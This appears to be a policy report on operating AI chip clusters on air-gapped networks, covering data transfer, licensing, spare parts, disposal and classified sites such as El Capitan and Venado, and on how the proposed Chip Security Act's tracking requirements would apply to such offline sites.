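The DLS is evidence that a closed site can run a periodic check without contacting the vendor. Thousands of machines can renew their permission from a local server, with one file crossing the site's boundary every three years. A tracking rule could use the same arrangement to deliver an offline licence, a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working.

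The DLS would need changes before it could serve as an export control. It licenses software, and a large training cluster that runs jobs directly on its hardware usually has no use for vGPU. Nvidia learns when a customer downloads a new licence file, but not where the DLS is or whether the customer has moved it. Three years is also long for an export control, since chips diverted just after a renewal could run for almost the whole period. A 90-day licence would shorten that to three months, but every closed site would need about four deliveries a year. The server also needs an accurate clock, and at an offline site the owner sets it. A regulator who relies on expiry dates would want a time source the owner can't change.

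### Bringing in data and weights

Model weights and training data are the largest loads that cross the boundary. The time on the link is simple to work out:

*seconds* = 8 × *bytes* / *bits per second*

A one-way link running at 10 gigabits per second would transfer one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits, in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. One terabyte is a reasonable size for a large model, since IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* puts the weights of leading models at terabyte scale. A 60 TB training set would take a little over 13 hours. It would hold about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, at roughly four bytes each.

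Approved equipment can be slower. Owl Cyber Defense's *OCDS-FT15* (2019), a data sheet for a device that sends files one way into top-secret networks, lists a maximum speed of 1 gigabit per second. Livermore uses a one-way link for everyday files and magnetic tape for very large ones. Operators write the tape on the open side and carry it to the classified side, generally within four hours. The tape system can hold up to 3 TB. If a full load crosses in four hours, tape moves data at about 1.7 gigabits per second, faster than the Owl device.

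| Load | One-way link, 10 Gbit/s | One-way link, 1 Gbit/s | Tape, 3 TB every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | Up to 4 hours |
| 60 TB of training text | 13 hours 20 minutes | 5 days 13 hours | 3 days 8 hours |

These are best cases, with every link at full speed and the tapes running day and night. Scanning can take longer than the transfer. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, a blog post from a security vendor, describes a secret network where several scanning engines inspect every incoming file, but it gives no scanning speed. At an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, scanning 60 TB would take nearly 17 hours, longer than the 10-gigabit link needs to move it. Approval adds more time. Owl's device is authorised for 71 file types, so weights in any other format would need conversion or separate approval.

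At Livermore, getting permission to send files in is fairly easy. A user needs accounts on both networks and a computer coordinator's signature, and the permission doesn't expire. The user puts a file in a folder on the open side. Within five minutes the system queues it for the one-way link, and it typically arrives within 10 to 15 minutes, though large files and busy periods take longer. The one-way service holds 1 TB, so 60 TB would need at least 60 batches. The laboratory tells users to send very large one-time loads by tape.

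A one-way link can't send back an acknowledgement, so the sender doesn't learn whether a file arrived intact. Livermore's system sends no notice of arrival over its fast link, so users have to check the other side themselves. To detect damage, staff can compare checksums, short numbers derived from a file's contents, computed on both sides. If the checksums differ, someone has to report it by another route and send the file again.

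Livermore's transfer system replaces hyphens and spaces in file names with underscores. Developers usually split a large model's weights into dozens of files with hyphens in their names and add an index that lists each file by name. After the transfer, the names in the index would no longer match the files, and the model would fail to load even though all the data had arrived. Livermore's remedy is to pack the files into one archive before sending them.

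Developers may prefer to send their most sensitive weights by courier. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the Vox article's account of an OpenAI representative who arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, for installation on Venado. The machine then moved to its classified network, and in late August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there. A later model would need another delivery, by courier or through the laboratory's own transfer system.

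### Getting results and fault reports out

Traffic out of a classified network is much slower, because a person has to confirm that it contains no secrets. *Trusted Download*, an older US guide for defence contractors, explains that most of their classified systems can't recognise information by its content, so they treat everything they hold as classified at the system's own level. For example, a log of fan speeds on a secret system counts as secret until someone reviews it.

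Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has no electronic link from its classified network to its open one, and its *Bulletin 489* confirms that files leave only on tape that an operator carries. Most users may not send anything out. Those who need to must specify the file types, get their division or department head's approval, and renew the account every year. They also give their clearance level and an approved transfer plan on the laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* request form.

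A user with permission copies a file to the transfer server and then contacts a reviewer, called a derivative classifier, who has the authority to decide whether information is classified. The reviewer moves the file to an area that the user can't reach, so that nobody can alter it during the review, and then reads it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory requires a second reviewer to confirm the decision. If both pass the file, staff send it across by tape, which takes another one to two hours. If it fails, the system deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied. Users learn the outcome by asking the reviewer or checking a log on the classified server. Livermore gives no typical time for the review.

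Livermore's review process accepts only text, apart from a special procedure for images and films. This works for a table of results but makes it hard to report faults. When a chip crashes, the manufacturer's engineers often want a memory dump, a binary copy of what the chip held, but Livermore's reviewers must reject binary files. The site can send a short text extract of the error messages, which may be too little for a diagnosis, or bring in an engineer with the right clearance. If this hampers repairs, the site would see cases stay open for a long time while the same fault keeps coming back.

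Industrial sites with an outward-pointing data diode avoid this delay, because their logs can flow to the manufacturer continuously.

A signed message from a chip would face the same review as a log. Staff could write its signature out as text, but the characters would look random, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether anything was hidden in them. Reviewers would probably want an agreed format and a strict limit on length. Even then, the message would take hours to leave the site, which rules out any check that needs a reply within milliseconds.

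### Repair, spares and disposal

Hardware keeps failing after a site is sealed off. A connected data centre can let the manufacturer's technicians in and send faulty boards back under warranty. A classified site needs technicians with clearance, or staff to escort those without it, and it needs replacement parts already in the building. The number of spares it needs depends on how often chips fail at scale. With too few, a growing number of nodes stay out of service until new stock arrives, but a large stock means keeping working accelerators in storage, where they can't respond to checks.

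A failed part often can't leave the site, because boards carry small memory chips that keep their contents without power, and a laboratory may not be able to prove that it has erased them all. The clearest public example is the retirement of Livermore's Sierra supercomputer. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, citing Wired, reports that staff removed the batteries by hand, sent system boards and processors to an industrial shredder and had the flash memory ground to powder. Livermore hasn't described what it did with parts that failed while Sierra was in service, but boards holding classified data presumably needed the same treatment.

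Unclassified laboratories have more choice in disposing of hardware. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory retired its Titan supercomputer, most of the graphics chips were recycled because their custom packaging made resale impractical. The laboratory's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) reports that some became spares for another large system. The laboratory still destroys storage. Its *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes staff shredding more than 32,000 hard drives, although none held classified data.

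Both practices cause errors in a chip registry, a list of which chips exist and who holds them, if it relies on returned parts to learn that a chip is dead. Consider a closed site with 1,900 accelerators, about the number in France's EXA1-HE. If 5% failed each year, an assumed rate, the site would destroy 95 a year, and after five years the registry would still list 475 chips that no longer existed. An inspector who counted the racks would find those chips missing, and an owner who had diverted 475 chips could claim that they had been destroyed too. Spares that move between sites, as Titan's did, also cause errors, because the registry lists them at their old address.

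So the registry needs a record that doesn't depend on returns. Staff could note a chip's serial number when they remove it and have a second person witness its destruction. The operator would then send the manufacturer or BIS an attestation listing the numbers. The list is text, so it could pass a review like Livermore's. The attestation would still rely on the owner's word unless the witness came from outside. Alternatively, a site could keep dead boards in a locked room until the next on-site audit, let the inspector read the numbers, and then shred the boards. This takes up storage space and delays the destruction of parts that may hold secrets, so security officers may resist it.

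### What replaces the outside connection

| What a connected cluster gets from outside | Offline substitute | Known time or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's help in finding faulty parts at the start | Open test phase before the boundary closes | Months for Sierra |
| Drivers, libraries and containers by download | Internal mirror, filled from a reviewed disk or an approved link | Patch delay unpublished |
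| Licences from Nvidia's online service | Licence server on site, with a file carried in by hand | File valid for three years |
| Data and weights by download | One-way link, tape or courier | 13 minutes per TB at 10 Gbit/s; about 4 hours for a tape transfer at Livermore |
| Results sent by network | Text files that two people review, then tape | One to two hours after review at Livermore |
| Remote diagnosis of faults | Short text extract, or a cleared engineer on site | Unpublished |
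| Replacement parts under warranty | Spares on site; failed parts stay or go to the shredder | Depends on failure rate and stock |
| Record of dead chips through returned parts | Serial numbers in a written attestation, or dead boards kept for an on-site audit | No published practice |

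## How large an AI cluster has been run offline, and at what cost

The largest offline machine with a published size is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore with 44,544 accelerators. It simulates nuclear weapons, so it is strong evidence that a very large simulation machine can run offline, but only indirect evidence about AI. There is good evidence that a trained AI model can be served offline. Los Alamos runs one of OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer, and Microsoft offers another in its classified clouds, though the announcements don't give the number of chips in use. None of the known sites is an example of offline training at the scale of the leading AI companies.

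These differences affect the size of any exemption. A laboratory that only queries a finished model may need a few dozen chips, while a company that trains a leading model may need 100,000.

### El Capitan and large simulations

The reference page *El Capitan* lists 11,136 nodes for the machine, each with four AMD MI300A accelerators, and a peak power draw of 34.8 megawatts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it, and Livermore operates it for researchers at all three US weapons laboratories. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) puts the cost at $600 million, or about $13,500 per accelerator including the rest of the machine. That price doesn't show how much offline operation adds.

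Livermore did most of the preparation while the machine was still on an unclassified network. According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), the first nodes arrived in March 2024 and HPE staff installed them through May. Administrators got access in June, outside the classified network, and the first users followed. Livermore accepted the finished system in October. The acceptance tests included cosmology, climate and neural-network software, and three of the laboratory's simulation codes ran on 2,048 or 4,096 nodes. Staff also improved the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to nodes, so it could detect faulty hardware and take it out of service, which is especially useful once outside engineers can no longer log in.

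The machine moved to the classified network in March 2025. Livermore Vine (2025), a local news site, had reported in January that full classified deployment would come in March, but production use began in September, after what Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) calls six months of final preparation. Early users were running classified work by the summer. The laboratory's annual report dates the end of the open phase to March 2024, which must be an error, because the first nodes only arrived that month. Classified production began 18 months after the first delivery.

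Work on El Capitan began long before delivery. AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights* describes more than five years of effort and three prototype systems, each fast enough to rank among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Livermore also has Tuolumne, a smaller unclassified machine with a similar design. If a program crashes on El Capitan, staff can probably try to reproduce the fault on Tuolumne and show it to the manufacturer without a classification review. Few owners of a closed cluster could afford a second machine for this.

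Failures disrupt El Capitan's workload less than they disrupt AI training. Livermore says the machine can run 3,000 standard 3D simulations in a day, or 170 high-resolution ones. If the high-resolution jobs ran one after another on the whole machine, each would take about eight and a half minutes. Training a large AI model is a single job that runs on thousands of synchronized chips for weeks, and one failed chip usually stops all of them.

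Supercomputers and AI clusters need similar hardware maintenance. Failure rates on Aurora, another US supercomputer of this class, are in line with those of recent large AI training clusters, according to *Aurora* (2025). If El Capitan is like Aurora, Livermore's staff are repairing hardware on a closed network at about the pace an AI cluster of that size would require.

### Venado and serving a model offline

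Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is much smaller. The laboratory lists 2,560 Grace Hopper chips and another 920 units with only conventional processors. The machine opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on unclassified research, including materials science, disease treatment and power grid resilience.

In January 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), the official in charge of simulation and computing explains that the laboratory had always planned to move Venado to its secure network, but did so quickly because of the pace of AI progress. By late August, OpenAI's o3 was running on the machine, which researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and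 Sandia share. They planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats.

The operator and OpenAI have both confirmed this case publicly and named the model and the machine, so there is little doubt that a weapons laboratory can serve a modern AI model on a closed network. The case doesn't show how many chips the service needs, because Venado also runs simulations. A rough minimum comes from memory. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, and each Grace Hopper has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, then

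1,000 GB / 96 GB ≈ 10.4

so 11 chips can hold one copy, less than half of one percent of Venado. Answering questions needs extra memory for each user's conversation, and a busy service would run several copies, but a small agency could still serve a terabyte-scale model from a few dozen accelerators. If an agency asks to exempt several thousand chips for this purpose, BIS can reasonably ask how many users it expects.

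### A design for secure inference sites

Venado is a general-purpose supercomputer that Los Alamos adapted to serve a model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a facility built only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions. The design aims for Security Level 5, which is meant to protect a model's weights, algorithms and users' data from the most capable states.

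RAND's concept-to-circuit method starts from the security goals, works down to individual circuits, and adds only the features that the job needs. For the most critical components, RAND recommends formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple parts, so a system with few features is easier to prove safe.

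RAND divides the data centre into separate partitions, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes and formally verified protocols control what passes between partitions.

RAND accepts that constraints such as fixed software make the design unsuitable for most users, and recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Any program that checks the chips would have to be in the design before the software is frozen. Adding it later could mean repeating part of the proofs.

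The authors think developers could build such a site today with proven technology, but they also call for detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has tested the complete system. The design is therefore much weaker evidence than Venado, and it covers only inference. Even planning such a site takes unusual skill. Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, describe in a set of slides how they used a method called STPA to plan the security of an AI data centre against state attackers. STPA starts with the losses an owner cannot accept and works back to the failures that could cause them. They found that it helped settle arguments about security by referring to what users needed, but that getting the details right required experts in each subject.

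A proposal in Congress would pay for prototypes of highly secure data centres. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026) proposed adding a demonstration programme to the House's annual defence bill. The Secretary of Defense would build and test the prototypes in consultation with the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The prototypes would include inference-only clusters that protect weights from theft and can prove cryptographically that they run only authorised work. This would test whether a closed site can produce trustworthy evidence about its own chips.

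The programme would also have to estimate the cost of building such sites or converting existing ones. The defence committees would get a briefing within 180 days of enactment and a report within a year. The text sets no budget or cluster size. The amendment has only been submitted. The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the House floor, and any that pass could still be dropped in negotiations with the Senate. A regulator would need to confirm that the programme is in the final defence act before planning around it.

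### Training a leading model offline

Training a leading model takes far more hardware than serving one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on clusters of about 100,000 chips, including tests on 98,000. According to *MCCL* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI are also racing to build single training clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. The table compares these clusters with the offline machines whose size is known or can be estimated.

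| Cluster | Accelerators | On a classified network? | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tests (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 98,000 | No | AI training |
| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,544 | Yes | Weapons simulation |
| Meta's Llama 3 cluster, 2024 (Lablup) | Up to 16,384 | No | AI training |
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 | Yes | Simulation and serving o3 |
| EXA1-HE, France | Probably about 1,900 | Probably | Weapons simulation |

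El Capitan has less than half as many accelerators as Meta's largest cluster, but it could train a large model. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips over 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from the AI infrastructure company Lablup. On paper, El Capitan's MI300A chips are about as fast as H100s at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training. El Capitan has 2.7 times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3, so at the same efficiency the run would take about 20 days. Livermore would have to give up that much time for weapons work and get the training software to run well on AMD chips. For a model of Llama 3's size, the shortage of public examples is therefore probably due more to what the owners want from their machines than to any technical barrier.

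France's Asgard and the planned CoreWeave and Leidos cloud are both meant for offline training, but neither has a published chip count, so they aren't evidence of how offline training works at 100,000 chips.

Even connected operators struggle at that size. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 chips they estimate a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes 10 minutes, which leaves

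(18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

of the time for training. Meta's remedy was to split the chips into groups that can fail and restart separately. This cut the stall to about three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. An offline site could use the same approach if its staff could get the software and adapt it to their own machine.

Faults would be harder to diagnose offline. On the 504-chip cluster in Lablup's report, five companies, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier, watched the same live measurements. Together they traced a storage bottleneck that appeared when 60 nodes worked at once but not in tests with two to four. Lablup thinks no single team could have isolated it. At a classified site, outside engineers would see only what reviewers released, unless they had clearance to work in the building.

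The developer's staff would also have to work under isolation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, lists what it would take to protect a developer's training methods from highly capable states: isolated facilities, intensive vetting, separated supply chains, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could need government support and years of preparation. A commercial developer competing on speed has good reason to avoid them, which is another likely explanation for the missing examples.

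There is therefore no public precedent for training a leading model on 50,000 offline chips. A foreign owner who claims to be doing this could be telling the truth, but BIS would be justified in auditing that site before smaller ones.

### How long a stock of spare parts lasts

A closed cluster also needs enough spare parts to last until the next delivery. Take one with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, which makes 1,250 servers. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so in a 30-day month the smaller cluster would have

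2.3 × 1.25 × 30 ≈ 86 interruptions

Most interruptions don't require a replacement part. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports 21 faults in three months on a training cluster. Restarting the server fixed 10 of them, and three needed replacement hardware from the manufacturer, which took days to weeks to arrive. If one fault in seven needs a part, 86 interruptions a month would use about 12 parts. This ratio is based on only three replacements, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

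The failure rate is also uncertain. Lablup recorded 17 failures on 63 servers in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day, and Meta's estimate of a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips works out to 6.4 on the same measure. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM figure of 2% to 5% for monthly hardware failures, many of which need repair by the vendor. The last column of the table assumes that the site starts with 500 spares, equal to 5% of its accelerators, and uses one for every replacement.

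| Source of the rate | Faults per 1,000 servers per day | Faults per month | Parts per month | Months until 500 spares run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 2.3 | 86 | 12 | 41 |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 4.9 | 184 | 26 | 19 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 chips | 6.4 | 240 | 34 | 15 |
| IBM's rate in *ReviveMoE*, if it refers to servers | Not given | Not given | 25 to 63 | 8 to 20 |

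If IBM's percentages refer to accelerators instead of servers, the cluster would lose 200 to 500 accelerators a month and run out of spares in one to two and a half months. That loss rate is far above the other estimates, so the percentages more likely refer to servers. In that case, a 5% stock of spares would last between eight months and a little over three years.

When the spares run out, the cluster shrinks. If 26 accelerators fail each month and each failure takes a whole server out of use, about 210 accelerators go idle every month, which adds up to a quarter of the cluster in a year. If staff instead move the working parts from broken servers into others, the cluster loses only the failed accelerators, about 3% in a year. Whether the manufacturer's design lets on-site staff do this matters more than the exact failure rate.

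A site can also reduce its losses by finding bad hardware before going offline. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators kept a server out of a job. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, estimates that leaving out the worst chips would raise the average time between errors from 67 to 190 hours per server. If the maker also eliminated certain hardware errors, the spare capacity needed for a training job would drop from 20% to 5%.

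Operators can't predict when a particular chip will fail, but Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, ranked servers by past failures and found that the riskiest 5% accounted for 64% of later failures. In the example cluster, that would be about 63 servers, which staff could replace during the open phase while the manufacturer still accepts returns. The ranking needs a failure history, so a site that disconnects after a few weeks would have little data to base it on.

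Spare parts can't fix every failure. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of storage failures to a firmware bug that made the drives read-only. A spare drive with the same firmware could fail the same way, so a closed site would need the corrected version from outside. The researchers also traced 37 interruptions, mostly from chips that produced wrong numbers without reporting an error, to seven servers. Some of those investigations took several days, and without the manufacturer's help, the site's own staff would need the tools and skill to do them.

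*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) discusses Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran servers in a sealed underwater capsule for two years without repairs. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, possibly because the capsule was filled with nitrogen and no one was inside to knock cables loose. Work from the failed servers moved to the remaining ones. The paper warns that losses would build up over longer periods. Natick is also a weak guide to AI clusters because their accelerators run hotter and fail more often.

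### What the laboratories can't show about a diverted cluster

El Capitan and Venado had advantages that a holder of diverted chips lacks. The US government paid for them, HPE's staff installed El Capitan, and OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to deploy the model on Venado. The laboratories that run them can also order replacement parts openly. Their success therefore doesn't show that a smuggler could run tens of thousands of chips without the manufacturer's help.

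The laboratories also do security work that a smuggler can skip. A diverted cluster has no secrets to protect from its own government, so its holder doesn't need to review every log or shred every failed board. The cluster can stay on the internet for software and data as long as its chips don't respond to location checks. The difficulty of running an air-gapped site therefore does little to deter diversion.

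The need for replacement parts constrains the holder, but slowly. At the failure rates from Meta and Lablup, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would need roughly three to eight replacements a month, so 120 spares would last 15 to 41 months. BIS can't count on such a cluster breaking down within a year, or on its holder asking the manufacturer for help.

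## Which offline clusters the tracking rules reach

A diverted cluster can run for years on a modest stock of spares, so BIS needs a legal power to find out where exported chips are. In early December 2026, Congress was close to granting that power. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first signal of support for the chip measures. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter.

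When Eastland wrote, the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. It has already survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes, though Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's defence bill.

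People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip bills had changed little. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered in June as an addition to the House's defence bill, is therefore a good guide to the likely wording. Small edits could still matter greatly to closed sites, so anyone drafting a rule should compare the final law with the June text clause by clause.

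### From location verification to a choice of methods

The Chip Security Act has become easier on offline owners since its introduction in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year and accepted other methods, including inspections. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, assumes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines.

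A smaller change came between March and June. The March version required Commerce to mandate checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires this only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself sends to Congress after a study. If the study found that no method works at sealed military sites, Commerce could write a rule that requires very little of them. An allied ministry that wants separate treatment for its closed clusters should therefore make its case during the study.

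The table shows the deadlines in the June text and the dates on which they would fall if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on recommended methods | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule | One year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
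| First review of stronger methods | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to use any stronger methods from that review | Two years after the review | 31 December 2030 |

Commerce would have only 95 days between the proposed and final rules to collect comments and settle how a classified foreign site should comply.

### What Commerce would have to verify

The phrases "air gap" and "offline" don't appear in the June text. It neither defines nor exempts closed sites, so their treatment depends on the general provisions.

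The main provision directs Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, who wants chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to".

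This is a much easier test than proving a chip's exact position. The owner of a closed cluster in France has to show that the chips are not in China, which in principle doesn't require naming the building. The test is also narrower than the usual meaning of diversion. Moving a chip without permission from one Malaysian company to another breaches its export authorisation, but the chip hasn't reached a destination of concern unless Commerce puts Malaysia on the list.

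Huizenga's text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination
- periodic written attestations that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that no illegal diversion to a destination of concern has taken place

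One of the four mechanisms is enough, and Commerce chooses which. Commerce may also vary the mechanism "by geographical region and by party", taking account of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. This is the most useful provision for closed sites, because Commerce could require pings from commercial clouds but accept an annual audit from an allied defence ministry. However, Commerce can only choose a different mechanism, so the ministry would still need one of some kind.

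The text also lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. Commerce may require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically securing the chips to supply that information. An allied ministry that wants to keep its sites secret could therefore pass an audit and still have them listed in a US government database. The text requires Commerce to seek comments on how companies should share information securely, but it has no separate rule for the addresses of secret sites.

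The final rule may also require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. That would allow time to fix a crashed program or a bad network route, but no repair would make a sealed site reachable. If Commerce required a daily ping and a report of each failure, a closed site with 1,900 accelerators would produce 693,500 reports a year, all describing a condition BIS already knew about. Commerce could avoid this by naming a method other than a ping when it approves the export.

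### Which chips the requirement covers

The June text applies to chips designed or marketed for data centres and to the computers that contain them. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches, so it would not cover most of the equipment in a general-purpose air-gapped cloud. It sets no minimum number of chips, so a ministry with 10,000 accelerators and a factory with eight would face the same basic duty.

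The date of export probably matters as much as the type of chip. The duty applies to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, and US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use. The most natural reading is that chips already abroad when the rule took effect would need no mechanism if they stayed with the same owner for the same use. France's Asgard and EXA1-HE were running before the bill reached its final stage, so their existing accelerators would probably be exempt. The German armed forces' clouds are due by the end of 2027, about when the final rule would appear, so their chips may or may not be covered.

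Replacement parts would gradually bring older sites under the rule. At the assumed failure rate of 5% a year, a site with 1,900 accelerators would import 95 new ones annually. After five years, a quarter of its chips would need a mechanism. An auditor would need serial numbers and shipping dates to tell these from the exempt older chips, which might sit in the same racks. Commerce could still check the older chips, because it has the power to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that a company has exported.

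### A classified cloud in the United States

The June text's requirements cannot be read to apply to chips in the United States, so they would not cover Amazon's and Microsoft's classified regions, the weapons laboratories or contractors' secure rooms. Industry arguments for weakening the bill because of US intelligence or weapons work are therefore irrelevant unless the chips are going abroad.

The text has no exception for US government users, so a classified server room at an American base in Germany would appear to need a mechanism for chips shipped there after the rule. Compliance should be fairly easy. If a US cloud company runs the room, it can sign the written attestation. If the armed forces run it, Commerce could treat them as a separate party with their own method, which might be no more than the inventory military units already keep.

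### An allied ministry's own closed cluster

Suppose a European defence ministry buys a new cluster like Asgard from Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2028 and runs it with its own staff on a network with no outside link. The chips are exports, so the ministry needs a tracking mechanism. Because a ping can't reach the chips, the mechanism has to be an audit, a written attestation or some other method that Commerce approves.

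The June text makes attestation awkward between allies, even though it looks like the natural choice. Attestation is open to US-headquartered entities, their subsidiaries, and any other entity that Commerce determines to be reliable. A friendly defence ministry could plausibly qualify as reliable. But Commerce must also determine that the US-headquartered entity "verifiably certifies" that it or its subsidiaries maintain continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

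Lawyers could read the condition in two ways. If it applies to every attestation, the ministry fails it, because no American company controls its cluster. The category of other reliable entities would then be almost useless, since those entities could vouch only for chips that a US company was already running. If the condition applies only when a US company attests, the ministry can attest without meeting any test of control. A French ministry would then face a lighter burden than Amazon, an odd result for a US export law.

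The condition also excludes many closed clouds that American companies sell abroad. When a customer or local partner runs Oracle's isolated region, or Google supplies a system that it can't access remotely, the vendor may have no continuous control to certify. The vendor could regain some control by posting its own staff on site, but a customer who bought the system to be independent of the United States may refuse.

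Disposal causes further difficulty, because an American company can't certify control over it if the ministry's staff shred failed boards themselves.

Commerce could settle the matter in its regulations by stating that the control condition applies only to US companies and setting a separate standard for allied governments. It could also skip attestation and approve a combination of methods under the fourth category, such as a ministry's signed inventory with an occasional audit. That category requires "significant confidence" but not an American operator.

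An audit avoids the question of control, but the June text doesn't specify who does the counting, how often, or whether the site gets notice. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them, and points to nuclear inspections as a better model. This criticism is stronger for offline sites, because connected sites can answer pings between visits. Inspectors also have to identify the chips they count. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers, a claim prosecutors have yet to prove in court.

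Random visits are difficult at a foreign intelligence site because the ministry has to clear the inspectors and may refuse to admit Americans. The word "periodic" is loose enough for Commerce to agree on different terms with each ally.

### A foreign factory with one closed rack

A factory in Malaysia might keep four servers, with 32 accelerators in total, on a closed network to protect its manufacturing recipes. If the chips are data-centre models, the factory needs a mechanism, just as the ministry does.

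BIS would already have some influence over this sale. In November 2026 it issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS could ask about the closed network before the chips leave, and make an audit or other check a condition of the licence.

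The factory has more choice than the ministry because its isolation is a business decision, not a legal requirement. It could let its chips send signed messages to one approved landmark server. Its insurers or security staff might object, but the owner can weigh the risk of that connection against the cost of an audit. An inspection visit for 32 chips is much like one for several hundred, so the cost per chip is high.

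Who can sign the attestation depends on who owns the factory. If the owner is a subsidiary of a US company and runs and repairs the servers itself, it can probably sign. A Malaysian owner could sign only if Commerce declared it reliable and read the control condition loosely. Commerce is unlikely to examine the reliability of every small manufacturer, so it might instead accept an inventory by the reseller that installed the rack.

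A lighter method could suit a site this small, and the provision that lets methods vary by party would allow it. But small sites could still be used for diversion. A hundred shell companies with 32 chips each would together hold 3,200, more than the 2,400 in the Malaysian smuggling case. Commerce would need to know who owns the companies before giving small sites easier terms.

### Why the waiver doesn't help

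The June text allows Commerce to waive "any requirements", which might look like a way out for a secret site. Before using the waiver, Commerce has to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and reach all of these conclusions:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Existing export control powers have not dealt adequately with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of competing foreign chips outside the bill's requirements.

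These conditions fit a market in which buyers are turning to foreign chips, such as Chinese ones, because American chips come with tracking. Commerce might be able to show that a mechanism at one ministry's cluster harms national security, but it could hardly show that a single cluster burdens American competitiveness. The volume of foreign chips is also unrelated to whether a site is secret.
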